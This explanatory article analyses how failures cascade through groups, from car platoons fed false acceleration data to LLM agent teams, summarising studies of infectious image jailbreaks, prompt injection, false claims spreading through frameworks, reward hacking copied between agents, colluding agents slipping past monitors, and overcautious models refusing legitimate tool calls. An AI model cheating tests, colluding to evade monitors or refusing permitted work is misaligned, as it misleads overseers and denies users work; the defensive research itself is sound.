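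Cars approaching a junction have no time for two rounds, but they can mark which objects they detected themselves and which they are only passing on, and name the original sender of the latter, so that a receiver counts each sighting only once.

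## How a local failure spreads through a group

An agent that copies a wrong answer makes one vote less reliable. If it also passes the answer on, the error can reach agents that have had no contact with its source. A *cascade* is a failure that spreads from one agent to others.

A failure can spread through a group as a physical disturbance, a message or a habit. When a car brakes suddenly, the cars behind it have to brake too, even if every message among them is true. A false claim or a hostile instruction spreads when agents act on it and repeat it. A habit spreads when agents copy a teammate without being told to. A filter that checks facts may stop the false claim, but it can't stop the braking and will probably miss the habit.

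### When to expect growth

Suppose each affected agent reaches k others, and each of those adopts the failure with probability q. One affected agent then leads to kq new ones on average, so growth is expected when kq is greater than 1. If k is 5 and q is 0.3, kq is 1.5, and the average number of new cases rises from 1.5 to 2.25 and then to about 3.4. If a filter halves q, kq falls to 0.75 and each step is smaller than the last. The average outbreak then affects four agents in all, including the first:

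1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

A filter that misses half of what it should catch can therefore still keep outbreaks small. Even when kq is 1.5 and there is no filter, about 32% of outbreaks die out by chance because the first few agents persuade nobody.

The rule assumes that every message reaches an agent that is new to the failure, that all agents are equally likely to adopt it, and that they decide independently. Real teams don't meet any of these assumptions. In a team of ten, messages soon reach agents that already have the error, so growth slows. An agent may believe a claim more readily if it hears it from three teammates instead of one, or from a planner instead of a reader. Agents that run on the same model also tend to react alike. If five independent agents each adopt an error with probability 30%, there is a 17% chance that none of them does. If all five always react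 the same way, that chance rises to 70%, and in the remaining 30% of cases all five adopt the error.

A small group can also fail completely without crossing the threshold. In a chain, each agent passes its work to just one other, so kq can't exceed 1. But if q is 0.95, an error that starts with the first agent still reaches the fifth 81% of the time.

### Braking along a line of cars

In a *platoon*, cars follow one another closely under automatic control. The platoon is *string stable* if a disturbance fades as it travels back along the line. *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) treats string stability as one of two basic requirements. The other is that a platoon of fixed size settles again after a disturbance.

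Each car has exactly one car behind it, so the effect on the line depends on how much each car enlarges or reduces the change in speed. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models from 2018 that used sensors, but no messages, to keep their distance. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour, using more than 1,200 miles of driving in total, and found that all seven would amplify disturbances. They then confirmed this for one of the car models by driving seven identical cars behind a leader. When the leader slowed by 6 mph (10 km/h), the slowdown grew by about 23% per car, reaching 25 mph (40 km/h) by the end of the line, and the last car's cruise control switched itself off. If each car had instead reduced the disturbance by 10%, the last one would have slowed by less than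 5 km/h.

The disturbance grows because the following car's sensors detect a slowdown only after it has begun, and its brakes then take time to respond. By then the gap has shrunk, so the follower has to brake harder than the car ahead did. If the car ahead broadcasts its acceleration, the follower can start braking sooner.

*Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* (Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla, 2018) calculates how much messages between cars reduce the gap needed to keep disturbances from growing. Without messages, the time gap between cars must be at least twice the delay between a command and the car's response. If each car also receives the acceleration of the r cars ahead of it, the minimum gap is divided by 1 + r. With a response delay of half a second, the minimum falls from 1 second to 0.5 seconds with reports from one car, and to 0.25 seconds with reports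 from three. Slow messages reduce this benefit, and *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles* (2024) derives a minimum gap that depends on the message delay. In simulations of another controller, *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) found that disturbances grew at a gap of 0.2 seconds but not at gaps above about 0.4 seconds.

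### What a false acceleration report does

Cars that exchange messages can follow each other more closely, which fits more cars on the road but leaves less distance to correct for a false message. Boddupalli, Rao and Ray (2021), in *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, simulated a car that keeps a gap of 1.2 seconds with sensors alone and 0.55 seconds with messages. At 100 km/h, that is about 33 metres and 15 metres. The follower gets too close if the car ahead overstates its acceleration, and drops back and wastes road space if the car ahead understates it.

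When the attacker added 1.5 metres per second squared to the reported acceleration in bursts, the follower was less than 0.55 seconds behind 80.6% of the time. With a constant addition of 0.1, it was that close 63.2% of the time. These percentages don't show how close the car came to crashing. Under the control rule the researchers used, a steady overstatement of 0.1 shortens the gap by less than two centimetres once the speeds settle, and one of 1.5 shortens it by about 24 centimetres.

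Larger lies can cause crashes. In *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017) simulated a line of eight cars in which the third, a genuine member of the group, reported false accelerations of up to 30 metres per second squared. Two of the three control systems tested failed almost completely. The other system tolerated the false accelerations, probably because each car took account of all the others, but it was the only one whose cars crashed when the attacker falsified its position. No ordinary car can accelerate at 30 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration due to gravity, so a simple plausibility check would catch the most extreme of these reports.

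Attackers can falsify data about the distance between cars. In a simulation described in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), false data made the fifth car speed up and hit the fourth.

A false report can also disturb the cars further back. In one simulation from *Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO* (2025), false data sent to the eighth car made the platoon string-unstable, meaning that disturbances grow as they pass from car to car. The detector raised an alarm within eight seconds, which is long compared with the half-second gap between cars.

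Boddupalli and colleagues' defence predicts how the car would respond to honest messages. If the actual response differs too much, the car ignores the reported acceleration and estimates it from its own sensors, and it returns to the 1.2-second gap if nothing else is safe. In four test attacks, the defence kept the gap between 0.55 and 0.75 seconds. At the most sensitive settings, only 25% to 35% of alarms were real, but a false alarm does little harm because the car just relies on its sensors for a while. The defence assumes that the attacker can't falsify those sensors.

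*Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) proposes a platoon that is string stable with sensors alone and uses messages only to improve performance. If the messages become unreliable, the cars can stop using them and still damp disturbances.

### Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early demonstration of a cascade among language-model agents, spread an altered picture through a group of simulated agents. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can read pictures. In each round, they paired off at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album of recent images and sent it with a question, and the other answered and saved the picture in its own album. The researchers made small changes to one picture so that agents would tend to choose it and then produce harmful text. Because agents sent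 pictures in every chat, they spread the altered one without further help from the attacker.

In groups of 256 agents, one altered picture in one album was enough to make about 98% of the agents produce the harmful text by round 24. In a simulation of one million agents, the failure spread to nearly all of them in 27 to 31 rounds, but the researchers had started with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computation. By their formula, starting with one album would have taken about 14 more rounds, assuming that every transfer succeeded and no agent recovered. Increasing the group from a million agents to a billion would also add only about 14 rounds, because the number of cases multiplies in each round.

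An agent recovers when newer pictures push the altered one out of its album. Let β be the chance that an infected agent passes the picture on when it asks a question, and γ the chance that it recovers in a given round. It stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average and asks the questions in half of them, so it reaches k = 1/(2γ) agents. With q = β, the condition kq > 1 becomes β > 2γ. If β is 0.8, the outbreak levels off with 75% of agents infected when γ is 0.1 and dies out when γ is 0.4.

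A defence can therefore speed up agents' recovery as well as block transmission. In one test, shrinking the albums from ten pictures to two reduced the share of agents producing the harmful text in round 16 from 78% to 54%, but this only slowed the outbreak. The attack required detailed access to the model, and the written instructions that Gu and colleagues tried for comparison infected no agents. Later the same year, Prompt Infection showed that written instructions could spread too.

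### How one false claim takes over a team

A cascade can start from an ordinary error, without a specially designed image. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six widely used software frameworks they tested, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with a reviewer.

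In their model, the threshold also depends on the shape of the network. An error grows at first if βρ > δ, where β is the chance of adoption over one link in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error. The network's *spectral radius*, ρ, measures how strongly its links reinforce one another. When the researchers fitted the model to their data, δ was between 0 and 2.5%, so agents hardly ever corrected the error on their own. The chance of adoption per link was 92% in chains, 67% in teams with a hub and only 37% in fully connected groups, but the fully connected groups had enough links to make up for the lower rate.

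In teams with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent in both frameworks tested. An error that began with another member reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because it could spread widely only if the coordinator adopted it.

Errors also become harder to correct over time, because agents build plans and code on the false claim. The team had produced one round of work containing the error by the second step and 3.9 rounds by the sixth. Xie and colleagues measured how much work a correction would have to overcome, but not how often corrections failed.

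An outside attacker usually has to give the false claim some authority. When the researchers inserted the bare claim as a message, it rarely corrupted the final result, although it did so in 46.7% of cases in one setting. When they presented it as company policy, the rate rose to between 85% and 100% in five of the frameworks. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a hub, yet the rate was 32% to 52% in CrewAI and reached 100% in LangGraph. The shape of a network is therefore a poor predictor of how vulnerable it is unless we also know what its agents pass on.

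One proposed defence splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It lets confirmed claims through and returns contradicted ones to the sender with the evidence. It labels uncertain claims or checks them against a knowledge base, depending on how strict the operator wants it to be.

| Setting | Runs whose final result avoided the error | Runs with a usable result free of the error | Tokens per such result |
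|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fast: label uncertain claims | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced: check uncertain claims from hubs | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict: check all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Checking only the hubs worked almost as well as checking every agent and used about half the tokens. Some results were weaker than the averages suggest. When the attacker presented the claim as company policy to a LangGraph team, the fast setting protected only 58% of runs. The method also requires a knowledge base that contains the right answer, which is easier to arrange in an experiment than in a company.

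Detecting errors without blocking or correcting them barely helped. Only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

### Cheating that spreads by example

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how reward hacking spreads. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered the study's 17 experiments, fixing their design and predictions in advance. They used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted work.

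Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the problem. A cheating agent could, for example, make its program detect the test and return the wrong answer.

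Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not receive it.

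From the second round on, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions in a shared file. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated after seeing a teammate do so wrote their own code rather than copying the teammate's word for word. In another experiment, the size of the effect varied between models.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
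|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Cheating therefore does not inevitably spread when agents work in a team, although the study tested only one Anthropic model.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the file (34%) still cheated. In a separate test, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. Even after being rejected, a cheat still showed agents how to pass the test. No honest solution could pass it, so the results are probably more extreme than they would be in ordinary work, where honest solutions can succeed.

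The habit could carry over to new tasks. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty file, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the old conversation.

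Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, but no label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others submitted honest work. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on one programming problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

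The planted cheater can't have caused all of the cheating. About 21 of the 191 ordinary agents in each network (11%) cheated in the first round, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Another experiment suggests that seeing teammates fail may have led some agents to cheat, since 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none that saw an empty file. The task also mattered, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

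Warnings limited the spread of cheating. When the planted honest agents told their neighbours that the test was faulty, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. But warnings were less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. Among warned agents, 82% cheated when the file listed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

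### Hubs, chains and fully connected groups

Agents can warn each other about a failure over the same links that spread it. The table compares three groups of ten agents. The growth figures use the condition from *From Spark to Fire* and assume that agents have a 50% chance of dropping an error in each round, which is much higher than the rate in the experiments.

| | One-way chain | Hub with nine members | Fully connected |
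|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way or one-way links | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| Steps for a warning to reach everyone | 9 from the first agent, never from the last | 1 from the hub, 2 from a member | 1 |
| Who can block a warning | Any agent along the way | The hub | Nobody else |
| How an error spreads | One agent at a time | To everyone once the hub adopts it | To many agents almost at once |
| Adoption rate per link above which an error grows | It never grows by this measure | 16.7% | 5.6% |

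A chain gives people the most time to notice an error before it reaches the last agent, but an agent that notices the error often can't warn the agents before it. If the coding agent discovers that the patch is fake, the reading agent may keep recommending it. In a fully connected group, the coding agent's warning would reach every agent immediately, but so would the fake announcement.

A hub is the most efficient place to put a check, but a failure there does the most damage because a coordinator that accepts an error may also drop the warnings that could correct it.

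Designers can use separate networks for work and warnings. For example, a team could pass its work along a chain, with a check at each step, and still let every agent send a short warning to everyone. Agents also need to notice the warning. In Vaid's tests, an honest agent's note above its own code in the shared file made almost no difference, whereas a message in the team chat greatly reduced cheating. A compromised agent could use any such channel to raise false alarms, so a warning might pause an expensive or irreversible step while other work continues.

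In a line of cars, braking passes from each car to the one behind, but a radio warning can reach all of them at once. If every driver brakes hard in response, the warning can cause the disturbance it was supposed to prevent.

### Why removing the source is not enough

Suppose the software team discovers that the patch was fake and shuts down the reading agent. The recommendation to use the patch is still in the planning agent's notes, and the patch itself may still be in the program. A helper that the coding agent started may still hold a password that the attacker can use. The next morning, a new reading agent opens the notes and repeats the recommendation.

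Yang and colleagues distinguish *containment*, which stops a failure from spreading further, from *recovery*, which restores what it has already affected. Recovery means finding every memory, file and agent that the failure influenced, withdrawing any authority they inherited, repairing them and checking that the system is secure again. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

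The threshold helps explain why an overlooked file matters. If ten agents read the notes each day and each has a 20% chance of adopting the false recommendation, the file infects two more agents a day on average, even after every previously infected agent is gone.

Restoring a backup removes an error only if the backup predates the error. If the false announcement entered on Monday and the team noticed on Wednesday, restoring Monday morning's backup also deletes more than two days of legitimate work. A record of each claim's source would let the team remove only the affected entries. Xie and colleagues' record of claims can serve this purpose, and they also suggest using it to trace errors through old message logs. The record works less well when an agent has blended a false claim into a summary or based a decision on the claim without mentioning it.

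In Vaid's experiment, replacing agents while keeping their notes worked fairly well against the cheating habit, but it would fail if the notes contained the error. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would stop other agents from copying them. Investigators might need to see the cheats later, so a team could instead move them to an archive that working agents can't read.

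A braking wave leaves nothing to repair once traffic flows normally again, unless someone has crashed, but false reports in a shared hazard map have to be removed. If the authority revokes a hacked car's certificates, other cars will reject its new messages, but the phantom obstacles it reported earlier may stay on the map. To remove the false entries without deleting real hazards, the map's operator has to know which entries came from that car and which later entries other cars based on them.

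## What safeguards cost, and when a group should communicate less

Safeguards reduce what a group gains by communicating. Signatures take up radio capacity, pseudonyms make Sybil attacks easier, and a filter that removes hostile instructions may also remove useful ones. Blocking every message would prevent attacks through the group's channel, but it would also stop members from using the channel to warn each other.

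### The most useful design at each level of resistance

Suppose we could test every possible design for a group and record two numbers for each: R, the share of attacks it resists, and U, the share of ordinary tasks it completes. The *tradeoff curve* gives the best cooperation still available at each level of resistance r:

U*(r) = the largest U among all designs with R ≥ r

The curve never rises as r increases, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer designs to choose from. Where it falls, there is a real tradeoff between resistance and usefulness. A design below the curve is a poor one, because another design would improve on it without giving anything up.

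Nobody can test every design, so we know only the best ones found so far. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) compared several defences for a single agent running GPT-4o on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which outside material often contains instructions that the agent needs. AuthGraph, DRIFT and CaMeL restrict what the agent may do, while PIGuard and PromptArmor look for hostile text.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Does another defence match or beat it on both? |
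|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | Yes, ATrust |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 31.2% | Yes, ATrust |
| ATrust | 63.3% | 4.4% | No |
| AuthGraph | 51.0% | 2.0% | No |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | No |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% | Yes, DRIFT |
| PromptArmor | 4.0% | 2.0% | Yes, AuthGraph |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | No |

Among the four defences marked "No", task completion falls roughly as more attacks are stopped, and it falls most sharply for the last few attacks. Replacing ATrust with AuthGraph stops another 2.4% of attacks but lowers task completion by 12 percentage points. Replacing DRIFT with CaMeL stops the last 0.8%, but the agent then completes no tasks. The undefended agent does not fit this pattern, because adding ATrust both stopped attacks and raised task completion. ATrust uses a small trained model to split outside material into pieces, and passes on only those that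 the task needs. The agent completed only about six more tasks out of 60 with ATrust, but there was clearly no loss.

The curve depends on the tasks and on the attacker. CaMeL decides what the agent may do mainly from the user's request, so it fails when the agent has to follow instructions it finds during the task. On AgentDojo, an older set of tasks, it completed 34%, compared with 71% for the undefended agent. *AgentSys* (2026) reports a similar 30% for CaMeL. Attackers who adapted to ATrust raised their success rate from 3.6% to as much as 12.1% in tests with GPT-4o mini, so a curve based on fixed attacks probably makes defences look better than they are.

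Whether a group must trade usefulness for safety can also depend on the type of attack. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) tested a team of seven finance agents. When the attacker's changes took effect only after a delay, a defence that compares each agent's answer with its tool results let 8% of attacks through and handled 88% of ordinary requests correctly. LlamaFirewall, a commonly used filter, did worse on both counts, letting 40% of attacks through and handling 70% of requests correctly. But when the attacker controlled a single agent from the start, an operator would have to choose between two defences. Comparing answers with tool results let 25% of attacks through and handled 67% of ordinary requests correctly, while checking tool calls let 47% through and handled 93% correctly.

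### Seven agents in a simulated laboratory

*Multi-Agent Security Tax*, an earlier paper by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), introduced that term for the drawbacks of securing agent teams. Its experiment simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different roles. A project manager received the research goal and assigned the work. After the team had processed two messages, an attacker sent one agent an instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. The attacker never wrote directly to the project manager or the robot engineer, so the instruction usually had to spread from agent to agent. Agents rarely copied it word for word, passing on their own versions instead.

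The researchers tested five OpenAI models from 2024 with four defences:

- *Passive instructions* told agents to beware of suspicious messages.
- *Active instructions* also told them to counteract the spread of such messages.
- *Passive vaccines* gave each agent a false memory of refusing a hostile request.
- *Active vaccines* gave it a false memory of refusing and then warning the others.

The false memories were about unrelated attacks, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a stranger's address. For each model and defence, the team ran 36 simulations, using each of 12 attack messages three times.

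In a separate test of cooperation, the researchers gave six harmless but unusual requests to each of 30 agents, which all had a history of seven messages. This made 180 trials for each model and defence.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
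| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The results for instructions support the idea of a security tax. Instructions prevented an explosion in about 11 more runs out of 100, but agents refused 26 to 35 more harmless requests out of 100. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, either kind of instruction prevented every explosion, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% or 16.7%, a drop that a test counting only explosions would miss.

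The vaccines added protection with no measurable drawback, so safeguards do not always carry this tax. On these two measures, the tax came from poor design. With instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on both, and its share of runs without an explosion fell from 86.1% to 72.2% or less. Active vaccines beat active instructions by only four runs out of 180, so the experiment shows that vaccines had smaller drawbacks, but not that they protected better.

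Accepting odd requests is a weak measure of cooperation, because a good colleague may be right to question one, and a team can accept every request and still coordinate badly. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring what the whole system achieves, such as whether the laboratory finishes its research. Their security measure is also weak, because a run counted as safe even if all the agents stopped sending messages. The vaccines might therefore have had drawbacks that neither measure could detect.

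### Measurements on newer models

*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work for different people and cannot see one another's files. It ran each of 124 tasks, such as agreeing on a purchase or booking a trip, without an attack and with four kinds of attack. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most tasks without an attack (61.3%), and attacks on it succeeded least often (3.0%). DeepSeek V3.2 completed 34.7% of tasks without an attack, and 51.7% of attacks on it succeeded. A better model can therefore improve both task completion and resistance to attack, but models that complete more tasks are not always harder to attack. Kimi K2.5 completed the second-largest share of tasks (51.6%), yet 40.5% of attacks on it succeeded.

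An agent can resist an attack and still get much less work done. Attackers rarely reached their goal against Opus 4.7, but it completed only 46.6% of tasks under attack, almost 15 percentage points less than when it wasn't attacked. It also sometimes resisted only partially. In one travel task, it refused to repeat a forged approval number and collected new consents from the travellers, but then submitted the booking with the approval field blank.

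*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared safeguards on the same tasks, whereas *WeClawArena* compares models. Teams of GPT-5.4 agents with a coordinator fixed several software bugs at once. In one attack, a compromised agent tried to insert security flaws, and in another, two agents colluded to do so. One safeguard was a monitor, running a smaller model, that gave each action a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and blocked those above a threshold. A "guardian" did the same but also read the earlier conversation. In another safeguard, a separate model without tools summarised all outside material for the agent that acted. Each figure comes from 50 runs.

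| Safeguard | Bugs fixed without an attack | One compromised agent succeeded | Two colluding agents succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions | 62.5% | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor, threshold 0.5 | 52.0% | 12% | 30% |
| Monitor, threshold 0.9 | 59.5% | 30% | Not reported |
| Guardian, threshold 0.5 | 57.5% | 12% | 34% |
| Separate reading model | 46.5% | 48% | 24% |

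Raising the monitor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced wrongful blocks in honest runs from 27 to 3 but more than doubled the number of successful attacks. Even at 0.5, the drop in fixed bugs was too small to distinguish from chance. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 honest tasks, but the agents recovered by trying another approach, so the wrongful blocks mostly created extra work.

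The separate reading model lowered the share of bugs fixed by about nine percentage points, with or without an attack, because its summaries left out useful detail. It also stopped fewer attacks by a single agent than the monitor did. None of the safeguards made a measurable difference against collusion. Each colluding agent's actions looked harmless by themselves, so a stricter monitor would mainly have blocked more legitimate actions. The tradeoff curve therefore differs for each kind of attack. The attacks followed fixed templates, which Hagag and colleagues list as a limitation.

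Retrying does not always help when an agent is overcautious. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined small models trained to resist prompt injection. The models refused legitimate tool calls before any hostile text appeared, and repeated attempts led to time-out rates as high as 99%.

### When a channel is worth the risk

Whether a group should keep a channel depends on how often someone attacks it and how much harm an attack does. Take some invented numbers. The expected harm per use is 10 without the channel, 6 with an honest channel and 50 when someone attacks it. The safety gain G is therefore 4. If an attacker interferes with a share a of all uses, the channel reduces harm as long as

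6(1 − a) + 50a < 10, or a < 4/44 ≈ 9%

Now add a fallback. When messages look suspicious, the agents ignore them and rely on what they can observe themselves, which limits the harm of an attack to 12. That is slightly worse than having no channel, because the agents need time to notice the problem. The channel now reduces harm as long as

6(1 − a) + 12a < 10, or a < 4/6 ≈ 67%

The fallback raised the break-even point without making attacks rarer, because it cut the harm each attack adds to an honest use from 44 units to 6.

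A fallback can also cause harm if it sometimes rejects honest messages. If false alarms raise the harm with an honest channel from 6 to 7, the limit drops from 67% to 60%. If they raise it to 9, the limit drops to 33%, and at 10 the channel is useless even if nobody attacks it.

It is hard to estimate how often attacks will occur, and the rate can change quickly, because attackers may wait until a group depends on its channel and can choose the moments when a false message does the most damage. A group therefore has more reason to rely on a firm limit on the damage an attack can do than on a forecast that attacks will be rare.

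A group can also communicate less by using the channel only where it helps most. Suppose honest messages reduce harm from 10 to 2 in half of all uses, such as at blind corners, and make no difference in the other half. Average harm with an honest channel is still 6. If cars act on messages only at blind corners, the channel reduces average harm there as long as attackers interfere with fewer than 8/48, or about 17%, of uses. The cars keep the entire safety gain and are no longer exposed to false messages elsewhere.

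Adding a safeguard to a team of language models can reduce risk more than cutting the links between them. In *ORBIT*'s browser tests, Qwen3-235B carried out 17% of harmful requests alone, 22% in a team of peers and 36% in a team with a coordinator. Any one of four safeguards cut the coordinated team's rate to between 7% and 10%, below that of the unprotected single agent. GPT-5.4 carried out at most 4% in every arrangement, so splitting up its teams would have reduced risk very little. In their earlier study of team design, Hagag and colleagues warn that a safety reviewer's judgement may become only advisory if the agents that act come later in the process. A team that removes links should therefore keep the one that lets a reviewer stop an action.

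### Letting messages add caution but never remove it

Unconfirmed reports at a blind corner and web pages about a software patch both called for the same rule: messages may make an agent more cautious, never less. If c₀ is how cautiously the agent would act alone and c(m) is the caution that the messages call for, the agent acts with the larger of the two:

c = max(c₀, c(m))

The drawback is that the group gives up every benefit of being less cautious. Cars in a platoon, for example, could no longer use messages to follow one another more closely.

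False warnings can still do harm, because an action that reduces one danger may increase another. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 7 metres per second squared for a phantom obstacle. The driver ten metres behind takes one second to react and then brakes just as hard. The second car hits the first at about 25 km/h. If the first car instead slows at 2 metres per second squared and the second driver responds as before, the gap shrinks by less than two metres before their speeds match.

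A gentle response can also be enough when the warning is true. At the blind junction described earlier, the computer has processed the first message by the time the car is 43 metres from the crossing. If the car then automatically slows at 2 metres per second squared, it is travelling at 36 km/h when it is 20 metres from the crossing and the other car comes into view. It can then stop within about 17 metres, even with a one-second reaction. So only if warnings come early enough can the car brake gently for unconfirmed ones and save hard braking for dangers that its own sensors confirm.

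Sometimes neither choice is more cautious. An aircraft that receives a collision alert has to climb or descend, and either could be wrong. Postponing a software patch is cautious if the patch is fake, but leaves a known flaw open if the patch is genuine.

An attacker may also just want to stop the work. In *WeClawArena*, attacks on the collaboration itself succeeded in 170 of 939 cases, and the agents did not complete the task in any of those 170. In one auction, the attack led buyers to bid too low for the seller to accept any of the bids. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which blocking spreads from agent to agent. If every agent that receives a warning pauses and passes it on, one false alarm can stop the whole team.

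A strict version of the rule would also make it hard for the team to restart after a false warning. A message withdrawing the warning would make agents less cautious, so they would have to ignore it. Warnings therefore need an expiry time, or agents need a way to check the danger themselves. The rule works best for actions that are hard to undo and easy to postpone, such as payments and deletions.

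### Encryption against inspection

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It has little use for basic safety messages, which every nearby car must be able to read, but it matters much more when agents exchange medical records or business plans. If only the two agents hold the keys, however, the people responsible for the group cannot read the messages either, and a monitor cannot check them for false reports or hostile instructions.

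*WeClawArena* depends on such access. It routes all messages, tool calls and file changes through a gateway that records them. Wang and colleagues warn that if agents can bypass the gateway, the records cannot reliably show whether an attack succeeded. A private encrypted channel between two agents would bypass it.

| Arrangement | Can outsiders read messages? | Can those responsible for the group? | Main weakness |
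|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | Yes | Yes | Anyone on the network can read private data |
| Encryption to and from a gateway | No | Yes | Whoever controls the gateway can read everything |
| Encryption between agents, with no other record | No | No | An attack may leave no evidence |
| Encryption between agents, with a log kept by each owner | No | Each owner can read its own agent's messages | Tracing an attack may require several owners to cooperate |

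A gateway is reasonable for a team with one owner, who already has a right to see the data. It is harder to accept between a hospital and an insurer, because whoever runs it can read both sides' messages. Yang and colleagues point out that wider visibility helps detect attacks but concentrates sensitive information and control in one place. Separate logs avoid this, but software outside the agent's control has to write them, because a compromised agent could leave out its own messages.

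Reading agents' messages does not guarantee that problems will be detected. *ORBIT*'s guardian read the conversation history and still failed to reduce collusion. Reading every message therefore reduces privacy and may not improve safety. Owners could begin by recording actions with outside effects, such as payments and file changes, and read the conversations only when those records suggest a problem. This reveals less private information but could miss a leak that happens entirely within the conversation.

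### What 44 evaluations leave out

To decide whether a group should communicate less, we need to know how much its communication contributes to failures. Most of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited do not isolate this effect. Of the 21 that studied failures a single agent could also have, only six compared the group with a single agent. Of the 36 that studied problems that require a group, such as collusion, only 12 included a comparison that varied the relationship between the agents.

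The attack success rates are not comparable either. Thirteen of the evaluations calculated one, but they counted different things. Suppose a team of seven agents runs ten times. The attacker steers one agent in six of the runs, and two of those runs end in harm. The rate is 60% if we count runs with a steered agent, 8.6% if we count steered agents (six out of 70) and 20% if we count harmful outcomes. For the same reason, the 3.0% for Opus 4.7 in *WeClawArena* and the 12% for GPT-5.4 with a monitor in *ORBIT* do not show which system is safer. *WeClawArena* counts final harm that a judge can link to the attack, while *ORBIT* counts any run in which an agent carries out a harmful action.

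In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the group is also fixed, with nobody joining or leaving, and the other two only let agents start helpers under the same administrator. A fixed group never has to decide whether to admit a stranger, how far to trust a new member or how to remove an old member's access. These safeguards take time and exclude some honest agents, and almost none of the measured results account for these effects. In open networks, where agents with different owners come and go, the best cooperation possible at a given level of resistance could be well below what these evaluations suggest.
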